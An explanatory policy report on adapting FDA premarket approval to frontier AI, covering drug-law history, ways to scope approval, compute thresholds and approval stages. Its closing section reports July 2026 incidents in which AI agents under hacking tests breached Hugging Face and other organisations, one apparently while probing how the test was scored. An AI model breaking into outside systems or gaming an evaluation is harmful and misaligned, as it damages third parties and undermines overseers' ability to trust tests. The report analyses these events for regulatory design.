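# FDA premarket approval as a model for regulating frontier AI

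## What FDA premarket approval is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety of medicines, medical devices, the food supply, cosmetics and products that emit radiation. Its strongest power is premarket approval, under which a company may not sell a new drug, or a medical device in the highest risk class, until the agency has examined the company's evidence and given permission. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies have suggested requiring similar approval for the most capable AI models. The FDA is a large agency, with a 2024 budget of $7.2 billion according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission, whose consumer-protection and competition powers have provided most US regulation of AI, had $430 million in 2023.

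### From labels to a gate

For its first three decades, federal drug law did not require approval before sale. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, officials could seize unlawful products or prosecute those responsible, and the law worked mainly through labels, according to the FDA's history, *Part I: The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Sellers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including heroin and cocaine, on the label, but needed no permission to sell them. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the labelling rule did not cover false claims to cure a disease. Congress amended the law in 1912, but the government still had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and it lost several cases over egregious products for lack of that proof.

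In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), and many of them were children.

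The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recover Elixir Sulfanilamide. They went through order slips one by one and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons had caused the deaths. The legal ground for seizing the rest was a technicality. The word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none, so the label was false. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no authority to act if Massengill had called the product a "solution". According to the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the firm's owner pleaded guilty in one of the federal cases, and the fine was $9,300.

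A reform bill had been stalled in Congress for five years. The deaths prompted Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The Act required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, though they could begin sales if the agency did not object within 60 days. It also formally authorised factory inspections and let the agency seek injunctions, according to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

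*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed design for approving AI models, opens with the Elixir and suggests that AI may now be in a quiet period before a similar disaster. The Elixir is a very favourable case for premarket approval because medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could destroy the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was lethal. Nobody has such a simple and decisive test for an AI model.

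The second disaster, thalidomide, happened mostly outside the United States. Doctors in Europe, Canada and other places prescribed the sedative for morning sickness. Its American sponsor applied to sell it under the name Kevadon, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had recently joined the agency. She refused to approve it because she thought the safety data were incomplete and more anecdotal than clinical, and she held to that while the company pressed her. She did not yet know that the drug caused birth defects. In 1961, reports began to arrive from abroad of thousands of babies with shortened, missing or flipper-like limbs.

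The FDA kept thalidomide off the market, but the 1938 Act controlled only the sale of drugs. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how companies routinely sent new medicines to doctors to "try them out" on patients. Thalidomide's sponsor had given it to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge. About 20,000 patients took it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial, and the FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the US.

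Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, chiefly about prices and extravagant advertising, with little success. After thalidomide, both houses unanimously passed his bill, with new provisions that the FDA had drafted. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 made several changes, which the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to prove through adequate and well-controlled studies that it worked. A drug could no longer go on sale simply because the FDA had not objected. Trial subjects had to give informed consent. The FDA could set rules of good manufacturing practice and had to inspect plants regularly. It also had to review whether the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 worked, a large task given that companies had filed some 13,000 applications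 by 1962, according to the FDA's *Part III: Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

Congress extended premarket approval to medical devices in 1976 through the Medical Device Amendments, which sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as elastic bandages, which need little beyond registration, honest labelling and sound manufacturing. Class II covers devices such as powered wheelchairs, for which the FDA can set further requirements. Class III covers products whose failure could kill, such as implanted pacemakers, and these generally need premarket approval based on evidence about the device itself. Many devices go through a lighter route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The device law is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than the drug law, because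 Congress faced a large and varied field of products and required full premarket approval for only a small part of it.

### One drug's way to the pharmacy

A company that has found a promising molecule first tests it on animals. Before giving it to people in the US, the company must file an investigational new drug application. The FDA can stop a human trial from starting or continuing by ordering a clinical hold. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. In Phases II and III, the company gives the drug to growing numbers of patients to find out whether it works and what harm it does.

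The company then gathers the results, the manufacturing data and a proposed label into a massive dossier called a new drug application. Agency reviewers examine it, inspectors may visit the plants it names, and the FDA approves the drug or declines to. After approval, the agency collects reports of adverse events and can demand further trials, have the label changed or take the drug off the market.

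By the time a company submits its dossier, the FDA has followed the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail (Carpenter and Ezell 2024). Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency's power over drugs, and his paper with Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, is the most careful attempt to say what an "FDA for AI" would consist of.

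### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell call the core of what the FDA does "approval regulation." They define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The definition requires both mandatory testing and a decision based on the results, and many regimes have only one of these.

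A licence may require only a fee, a form or a professional qualification, with no experiment. Audits and disclosure rules produce information, but they don't necessarily give anyone the power to refuse approval. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not allow officials to block a release because of those results.

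Joining the two changes how firms behave. Since the regulator's standard for launching a product is probably higher than the firm's own, the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. The regulator can write detailed rules about testing because it needs the results to decide. Drug companies also make more money from their newest products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so a company with one profitable drug on the market still has several more to submit to the same agency and good reason to maintain its relationship with it. On this account, most of the regime's cost comes from the experiments before the decision rather than the decision itself.

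Much of this reasoning comes from formal models. In one that Carpenter and Michael Ting published in 2007, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but every experiment is public. Carpenter and Ezell concede that reality is messier, since a drug's sponsor can hold trial records that the FDA has not seen. The assumption is still close enough to the truth in medicine to be useful. It is one of six conditions on which, they argue, the FDA's regime rests:

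- There is an identifiable thing to regulate, which in medicine is the molecule or the device more than the firm.
- The regulator can tell which firms are developing and testing such things.
- Tests exist that can find and measure the risk, because most of the likely harms are known and turn up often enough in trials for ordinary statistics to apply.
- The regulator can see whether a firm has carried out the tests it was supposed to carry out.
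- A firm cannot easily develop or market a product in secret.
- The industry has few enough firms to keep track of, and the institutions around it, such as the medical professions, help to keep the other conditions true.

Liver damage is an example of the third condition being met. Many drugs heavily strain the liver, toxicologists have studied the problem at length, and reviewers have standard measurements to consult. The list of things that could go wrong with a drug is manageable in practice, though infinite in theory.

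The law helped create several of the conditions on the list for medicine. A molecule under study has to fall into the legal category of "investigational new drug." Patents give firms a reason to declare what they have invented, and insurers are reluctant to pay for products that aren't on an approved list. A legislature could try to create some of the same conditions for AI, for instance by requiring developers to register their models. Measurable risk looks like the hard one, since a legislature can't create a reliable test by requiring one. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that frontier AI fits several of the conditions badly and that a simple copy of the FDA would not suit it, though they expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to improve the fit.

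### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. It is a neural network that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the network. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using worked examples, ratings of the model's answers and tasks that a computer can mark, until the model follows instructions, declines certain requests and can carry out long jobs with software tools.

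The largest training runs cost about $600,000 in 2017 and over $100 million by 2024, and Salvador expected a billion-dollar run by 2027 if the trend held. These costs keep the number of frontier developers small, which helps meet the second and sixth of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions.

Engineers don't program a model's abilities by hand, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Staff run it on standard sets of problems, check whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and try to get past its safeguards with prompts. Outsiders do some of this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a US government testing body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, according to *Trump's new executive order wants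 AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder, 2026).

Developers release models in two ways. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, so they can still change the model or switch it off. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download, alter and run them, and nobody can recall all the copies. In either case, the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time before the public sees it.

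### Who has asked for an FDA for AI

The comparison entered public debate in 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a well-known critic of the AI industry, suggested "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" as one guardrail at a Senate hearing. According to Salvador, those who have since publicly supported approval regulation include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND. By 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had also invoked the FDA.

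Libertarian writers opposed the idea almost at once, arguing that liability suits, duties of care and the industry's own rules could deal with harms from AI. They may be right about some harms, but Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies face both lawsuits and FDA regulation, so one can be useful without ruling out the other.

As of early December 2026, federal review of AI models before release was still voluntary. A June 2026 executive order provided for government testing but expressly ruled out mandatory approval. The White House finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 3 December, six large technology companies that had signed a separate accord with the administration agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration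 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is auditing in the sense used above, and it gives the government no veto.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would require some models to be reviewed before release, MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). Its prospects are hard to judge. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and many voters told pollsters that AI had strongly influenced their vote, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

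## Deciding which AI systems need approval

A law that requires approval before release must define what needs approval. Carpenter and Ezell put this first among their conditions, and drugs meet it much more easily than AI does. A drug is the same molecule whoever sells it, but a frontier model may reach the public as a chat app, a programming interface, part of another company's product or a downloadable file, each with different risks.

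### What the FDA approves

The FDA approves a product for a specific purpose. With a drug, it approves a particular molecule for the conditions stated on the label. With a device, the intended purpose also determines whether the agency has authority, because the statute covers only articles intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for certain related purposes. A chatbot is a device if its maker offers it to patients for diagnosis, but probably not if it only helps to train medical students.

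The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for an advisory committee, defines the legal term "intended use" as the general purpose of a product, judged by the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the label. Officials can infer that intent from what the company says and how it designs and distributes the product, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine the intended use.

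A narrow intended use limits what FDA reviewers have to evaluate. In December 2025, the FDA cleared an app called UpDoc to help adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their own clinician. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* warns against using it for type 1 diabetes. The intended use determines the population, the benefit (help with managing insulin) and the main harms (blood sugar that goes too low or too high), so reviewers did not have to ask how the app would respond to chest pain. They compared it with an older insulin program, the d-Nav System, which had the same intended use, and examined usability studies and software tests. The summary lists no clinical studies.

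UpDoc also contains a large language model, which talks with the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the doses, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The company claims to be the first to get such a product cleared. The FDA's published summary never mentions a language model, only a "Conversation Service". On 10 June 2026, about two weeks before UpDoc announced the clearance, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

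A device's intended use also helps determine its risk class and therefore its route to market. When a low- or moderate-risk device has nothing similar on sale to support 510(k) clearance, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify a new kind of device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules against some products that may legally be devices but pose little risk, such as a simple app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, and the Congressional Research Service found that most were cleared through 510(k). An "FDA for AI" modelled on how the agency actually treats software would therefore give most products a fairly light review.

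A drug's intended use limits what its maker may claim, but doctors can lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. Medicine tolerates this gap partly because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, professional standards and the threat of lawsuits regulate doctors. Most users of a general AI model have no professional licence that they could lose for misusing it.

### Model, system or application

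An AI regulator could require approval for the model's weights. It could require approval for the deployed system, which is the model together with its safeguards, standing instructions, software tools and terms of access. Or it could require approval for each application, such as a product for screening job applicants or reading X-rays.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the best-known case for requiring approval for AI applications. The FDA's method depends on being able to check whether a product is safe and effective, and AI Now argues that this is most feasible once the product has a definite use. A tool for reading X-rays, for example, has a right answer to compare against, a known group of patients and a measurable benefit. To approve a base model, the regulator would have to identify in advance every harm that might follow from any use, which the report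 calls a "potentially intractable" problem. It suggests that financial regulation, which has methods for handling risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. AI Now would still require developers to document their base models and training data, since nobody can evaluate an application properly without knowing what it is built on.

The AI Now Institute developed these ideas with a group of lawyers, doctors, computer scientists and former officials. Its earlier memo, *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, notes that the group did not always agree. AI Now takes no position on whether the US needs a new agency.

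Requiring approval only for specific applications would miss some dangers that a model poses whatever its use. The intended use is the seller's purpose, and someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network has a different purpose and won't seek approval for it. Carpenter and Ezell treat the potential for misuse as a usual feature of frontier models, and they point out that a thief could copy a model's weights, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf threatens almost nobody. Reviewing only specific applications could also miss general-purpose assistants, which many people use but which have no specific application to review.

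AI Now's objection is strong against a regulator that tries to list every possible harm, but weaker against one that checks a model for a few very dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. These abilities are hard to test for, but there are only a few of them. The two kinds of approval would deal with different risks, and a legislature could adopt both.

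Approving the deployed system lets the regulator test what people will use, including the safeguards, and gives developers credit for good safeguards. But it also makes the approval depend on things that are easy to change. Carpenter and Ezell observe that putting a model inside new software, such as software that lets it carry out tasks with outside tools, can alter its risk even if the weights stay the same.

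### The FDA's own difficulty with general-purpose AI

The FDA is now trying to apply its intended-use standard to products built on general-purpose models. It regulates the finished product but generally not the underlying model, since the model's developer usually doesn't intend it as a medical device. AI Now recommends a similar approach, so the FDA's experience is a useful test of it.

Generative AI can go beyond its intended use. The FDA gives the example of software that summarises a patient's visit to a doctor. If the software adds a diagnosis that the doctor never raised, it is diagnosing, which is a different use with different risks. Similarly, if the herb-and-drug app used a generative model, it might recommend another combination. An app that the FDA would have left alone could then do things the agency normally regulates.

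The lighter routes fit badly too. A device qualifies for 510(k) only if it has the same intended use as an older device and its technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA wrote in 2024 that generative AI was likely to raise such questions when compared with a device without it. A design like UpDoc's, which keeps the language model out of the dosing decision, may avoid this problem.

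Device makers may also be unable to find out how the models they buy were built or what data went into them. A developer may change its model without the device maker's involvement, yet the device maker remains responsible for the finished product. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems. It raised the idea of voluntary "master files", in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could cite in their own applications. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares such applications, a master file would not authorise the model for any use, and the FDA asked what would make the scheme useful when developers have little incentive to disclose. Master files would be a weak form of the documentation AI Now wanted to make compulsory.

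Under the approach in the discussion paper, the FDA would evaluate the final device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The agency would judge risk on two scales. One runs from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

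Among the paper's examples that Innolitics describes, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising a patient on adjusting insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor," and reviewers would consider how a long conversation might drift from information into advice. Patient-facing products may also need tighter controls, because patients are less able to spot a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

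These scales are also a sensible way to sort AI applications outside medicine, but they don't settle which applications the law covers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper rather than draft guidance, and comments on it closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices or how the scales match Classes I to III. The FDA paper acknowledges that some AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, would be devices and some would not, but it otherwise leaves open how to treat them. It also doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

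The FDA has classified devices for fifty years, and most uses of AI fall outside its medical remit. A general AI regulator would start without that experience and would have a wider range of uses to classify.

### Thresholds for covering a model

If the law covers models directly, it needs a rule that exempts most of them. Legislators have mostly based such rules on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, sometimes combined with a monetary threshold. None of the texts below requires approval before release, but an approval law could borrow their definitions.

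| Text | What brings a model or developer within it |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million |
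| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies supplying the computing power may be able to detect a very large training run. But compute only roughly predicts what a model can do. Some large models may be harmless, and a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous, which explains why the executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

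More efficient training makes the gap worse. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed to produce a dangerous ability each year. If the ability first appears in a model trained on 4 × 10²⁶ operations, then two years later a developer can produce it with 10²⁶, and a law that covers only models above 10²⁶ will no longer apply. The threshold would still cover the newest models, but the dangerous ability would have spread to developers outside it. Lowering the threshold each year would keep up with this, but the law would then cover more and more small developers and models that may have no dangerous abilities.

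A threshold based on revenue or spending is easy to audit, spares small companies, and covers the developers best able to pay for tests. However, it may also cover a rich company whose models are unremarkable and miss a dangerous model trained by a new company or a well-funded laboratory with no sales. A revenue threshold is particularly awkward for premarket approval because a developer's most important release may come before it has earned much.

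Measured capability is the criterion closest to what the regulator cares about. In his Senate testimony, quoted by AI Now Institute, Sam Altman proposed licensing "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and suggested testing whether a model could copy itself. Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered partly by their dangerous abilities, and counted those abilities even if the developer had added safeguards to block them. But nobody knows whether a model is covered until someone tests it, so the law must require some testing from developers who may turn out to be exempt. A dangerous model could also escape the approval requirement if the test is poor or the developer runs it half-heartedly.

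A mixed rule avoids some of these errors. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers must run a first set of tests, then use the results to decide which systems need approval. The EU AI Act has part of this design. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

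### Altered copies, open weights and the supply chain

When a company fine-tunes an existing model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data, the result may behave quite differently. Requiring approval for every altered copy would bring the regulator many applications for trivial changes, but requiring it for none would mean a company could get a cautious model approved and then remove that caution through fine-tuning.

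Lawmakers have also tried to use compute to decide when a modified model counts as new. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned copy as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally make a company responsible as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Both rules spare ordinary business customers, but neither would cover a small amount of fine-tuning aimed at removing a model's safeguards. A better approval rule would also depend on the effect of a change, for instance by requiring a new review of any copy that no longer refuses requests the approved model refused.

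Carpenter and Ezell also argue that having more versions makes it harder to learn from accidents. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all have the same hip implant. When an AI system causes an accident, the regulator has to work out whether what it learns applies to other systems built on the same model.

Approving a deployed system is almost meaningless if the model's weights are published, because each user can build a different system and leave out the safeguards. The regulator would have to approve the weights themselves, assuming that someone will fine-tune them and remove the safeguards. This test would be harder to pass than the one for a closed model, but publishing weights is also harder to undo than releasing a closed model.

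With closed models, the regulator still has to decide whether to hold the developer or the companies that deploy its model responsible. A deployer may add its own safeguards and monitoring, and it knows how the model will be used and by whom. But deployers often have less expertise and money, and lack access to private information about the model. Requiring each of them to test the model from scratch would produce many poor tests. It makes more sense for the developer to be responsible for the model's general abilities and each deployer for its particular use.

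### Counting approvals for one model family

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), listed the model as available through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks and cyber defence, and OpenAI planned looser safeguards for customers in a separate programme.

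If the law licensed developers, OpenAI would need one licence and no separate approval for Astra. If the law instead required approval for each model, Astra would need its own approval, and so would a successor with newly trained weights.

If the law required approval for each deployed system, the number of approvals would depend on what makes two systems different. If only differences in safeguards counted, the public version and the less restricted version would each need one approval. If differences in tools and terms of access also counted, each access route would need its own approval. The public version would then need four and the less restricted version at least one, for a total of at least five.

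Nobody can say how many products would need approval, because that depends on what customers build. If 100,000 businesses used OpenAI's Astra and one in a hundred made a single high-risk product with it, the regulator would receive 1,000 applications. Under its current approach, the FDA would review only the medical devices among those products, each for its own intended use, and Astra itself would need no approval. All 1,000 applicants would need to describe the same model, so the regulator would save a great deal of work by requiring OpenAI to file that information once.

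## Deciding at which stage approval is required

A law that requires approval for some AI systems must also specify when developers have to obtain it. The FDA's control over a drug begins years before sale, when the company first wants to give it to a person. An AI law could first require approval before a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or releases it.

### How the FDA controls a drug before sale

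Federal law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug between states, even to the doctors who would test it. An investigational new drug application is in effect a request for an exemption. FDA regulations require the company to submit its animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, a trial plan and the qualifications of the doctors who will run the trial. It must then wait 30 days. The trial can start if the agency raises no objection in that time and an institutional review board, which reviews the ethics of research on people, has also agreed.

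The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold. The usual grounds are that the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, that the doctors are unqualified, or that the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. When the agency suspends a trial, the doctors may not enrol anyone else, and they must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their safety. The trial resumes only when the agency agrees. After learning of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, the company has seven days to report it to the FDA.

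Clinical trials test a drug on more people as evidence accumulates. Phase I usually involves fewer than 100 people and lasts several months, Phase II involves up to several hundred and lasts up to two years, and Phase III involves up to 3,000 and lasts one to four years. These figures come from *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI.

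Companies start with small trials to limit the damage if a drug turns out to be very dangerous, and they look for rarer harms in the later, larger phases. If a drug seriously harms one patient in ten, it will injure about 10 people in a trial of 100 and about 300 in a trial of 3,000. But if it harms one patient in 1,000, the smaller trial has only about a 10% chance of including even one case, while the larger has about a 95% chance.

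FDA regulations impose an automatic wait of up to 30 days only on the original application, although *Certified Safe* describes the agency as reviewing each phase for that long. A later trial under the same application can start once the company has sent the plan to the FDA and a review board has approved it. The FDA can still order a hold at any time.

The process is lighter for software. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the hypothetical example of a program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to draw blood. Its developers would normally skip animal tests, and they ask the FDA to let them observe the device in use instead of running randomised trials. They then test it on 50 patients at each of 15 sites. The FDA must still approve their plan before they try the device on anyone.

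The FDA had no such control over trials at the time of thalidomide. A law that required approval only before an AI model's release would leave a similar gap.

### Matching the stages of AI development

A developer exposes more people to a model as it moves from training to general release, so its stages can be roughly compared to those of a drug.

| Stage | Who could be harmed | What a regulator could examine | Nearest stage for a drug |
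|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Few people, unless someone later steals the model | Plans, forecasts and security | Laboratory work, which needs no FDA permission |
| Internal testing and use | Staff, and outsiders if the model can reach the internet | The model itself | First human trial |
| Limited release | Chosen customers or researchers, and people affected by what they do | Results of internal tests | Phases II and III |
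| General release | The public | All earlier results | Approval for sale |

The analogy with the FDA is weakest for training, because a company may invent a molecule and test it on animals without the agency's permission. *Certified Safe* argues for control before training mainly because a highly capable model is worth stealing as soon as it exists.

Internal testing of an AI model resembles a first human trial, but it puts different people at risk. Phase I volunteers have consented, and the doctors know who they are, whereas an AI agent with internet access can affect strangers who don't know about the test.

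A limited release may not reveal how people would misuse an AI model. Drug trials don't have this problem because a drug's side effects don't depend on the patient's intentions, whereas harm from an AI model often depends on its user's. Developers tend to give early access to people they trust, who are the least likely to misuse the model. A limited release without incidents is therefore decent evidence that the model won't cause accidents, but poor evidence that criminals won't misuse it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests adding expert testers who deliberately attack the model. This would help, but they may not think of everything a criminal would.

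### Approval from planning to release

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval at several stages. Salvador modelled the process mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, and borrowed some elements from the FDA. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the process, which would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

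The process starts with informal talks and a report of how much computing the developer intends to use. A developer above the threshold then applies for a training authorization. In the application, the developer describes the model, the training data and the planned uses, sets out a timetable, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate for the model it expects to produce. It must also forecast, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at each of various checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). A board of officials and independent experts checks the application before training may begin.

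The forecasts determine how strict the safeguards must be. The developer has good reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating them may mean having to stop training partway. If tests of checkpoints during training give results outside the margin, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases the board can halt the run, which is the design's closest equivalent to a clinical hold. It could do so, for instance, if the model already matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and the developer expects it to improve much further.

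While training continues, the developer and the regulator draw up a test plan and a certification basis, which is the list of requirements that the finished model must meet. In aviation, most of these requirements come from standard rules, and the FAA adds special conditions for unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions. Salvador gives the example of an AI model that turns out, during training, to be able to browse the web by itself. The regulator might then require it to avoid pages that website owners have closed to automated visitors.

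Writing the requirements during training saves time, but a developer may spend a lot of money before it knows exactly what its model must do to pass.

Salvador calls the stage after training "compliance showing and finding," using the FAA's terms. The developer runs the tests and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator repeats a sample of the tests and decides whether it agrees. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, ask for approval for a narrower use, or change the model and repeat many of the tests. When the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may deploy it. Any other deployment, including inside the company, is illegal.

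Neither the FDA nor the FAA offers much precedent for the training authorization. Salvador acknowledges that the design calls for closer supervision of training than the FAA gives to the building of a prototype aircraft. The case for the authorization therefore has to rest more on dangers specific to AI, such as theft, than on either agency's record. *Certified Safe* allows that the law might at first require approval only before release and add the training authorization later.

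### Approval where risks begin to spread

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal draws on the FDA's regulation of the riskiest medical devices and is less demanding before training. The institute chooses when to require approval based on a principle it takes from the FDA, that approval requirements work best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread or do harm.

Developers would have to notify the regulator of large training runs and document their data and models, but would not need permission to train. The notice would give officials time to prepare. The paper also suggests a register of advanced chips, so the regulator could spot large unreported runs.

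The finished model would then go through something like clinical trials. The developer could deploy it in a sandbox, on a small scale and in real but controlled conditions, under the regulator's supervision. Alternatively, the developer could release it in stages, beginning with a small group such as vetted researchers. Tech Policy Press interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the paper, in 2023. Dunlop favoured a slower rollout over the usual practice of releasing a model widely and fixing what goes wrong, because a wide release is very hard to reverse.

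The developer would need the main approval just before making the model widely available to businesses and consumers. To get it, the developer would submit the results of its own tests, outside audits and the sandbox. Since there is no agreement yet on good safety standards for these models, the regulator would first ask for openness and exploratory evidence, then set firmer thresholds as it learned more.

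Some uses of an approved model would need another approval. A company putting the model into a critical energy system, for example, would still have to satisfy the energy regulator, though that review would be easier because the model had already passed the general one. The Ada Lovelace Institute includes this step to catch risks that depend on the setting, such as worse results for one group of people than another.

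Requiring approval before a model goes on the market suits harms that spread through customers, but it helps less when a model does damage before the developer has offered it to anyone.

### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, investigated independently and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

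The harm in these cases came from the developers' own tests, not from customers using a product. A law that required approval only before release would have given a regulator no say over how the companies ran those tests. It might even make such accidents more common, because approval regulation causes firms to test more, and testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it a chance to use them. The FDA deals with the same problem by regulating trials as well as sales.

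Requiring approval earlier might not have prevented the breaches. *Certified Safe* would have required the companies to run dangerous experiments in protected environments, with safety measures that a regulator had checked beforehand. But the Hugging Face attack involved agents that should have been isolated from one another, according to METR, and Anthropic's failures came from incorrectly configured tests. In both cases, a regulator could have approved a sensible plan that then failed. Authority over this earlier stage would have been more useful after the breaches, when someone had to decide what should stop and for how long.

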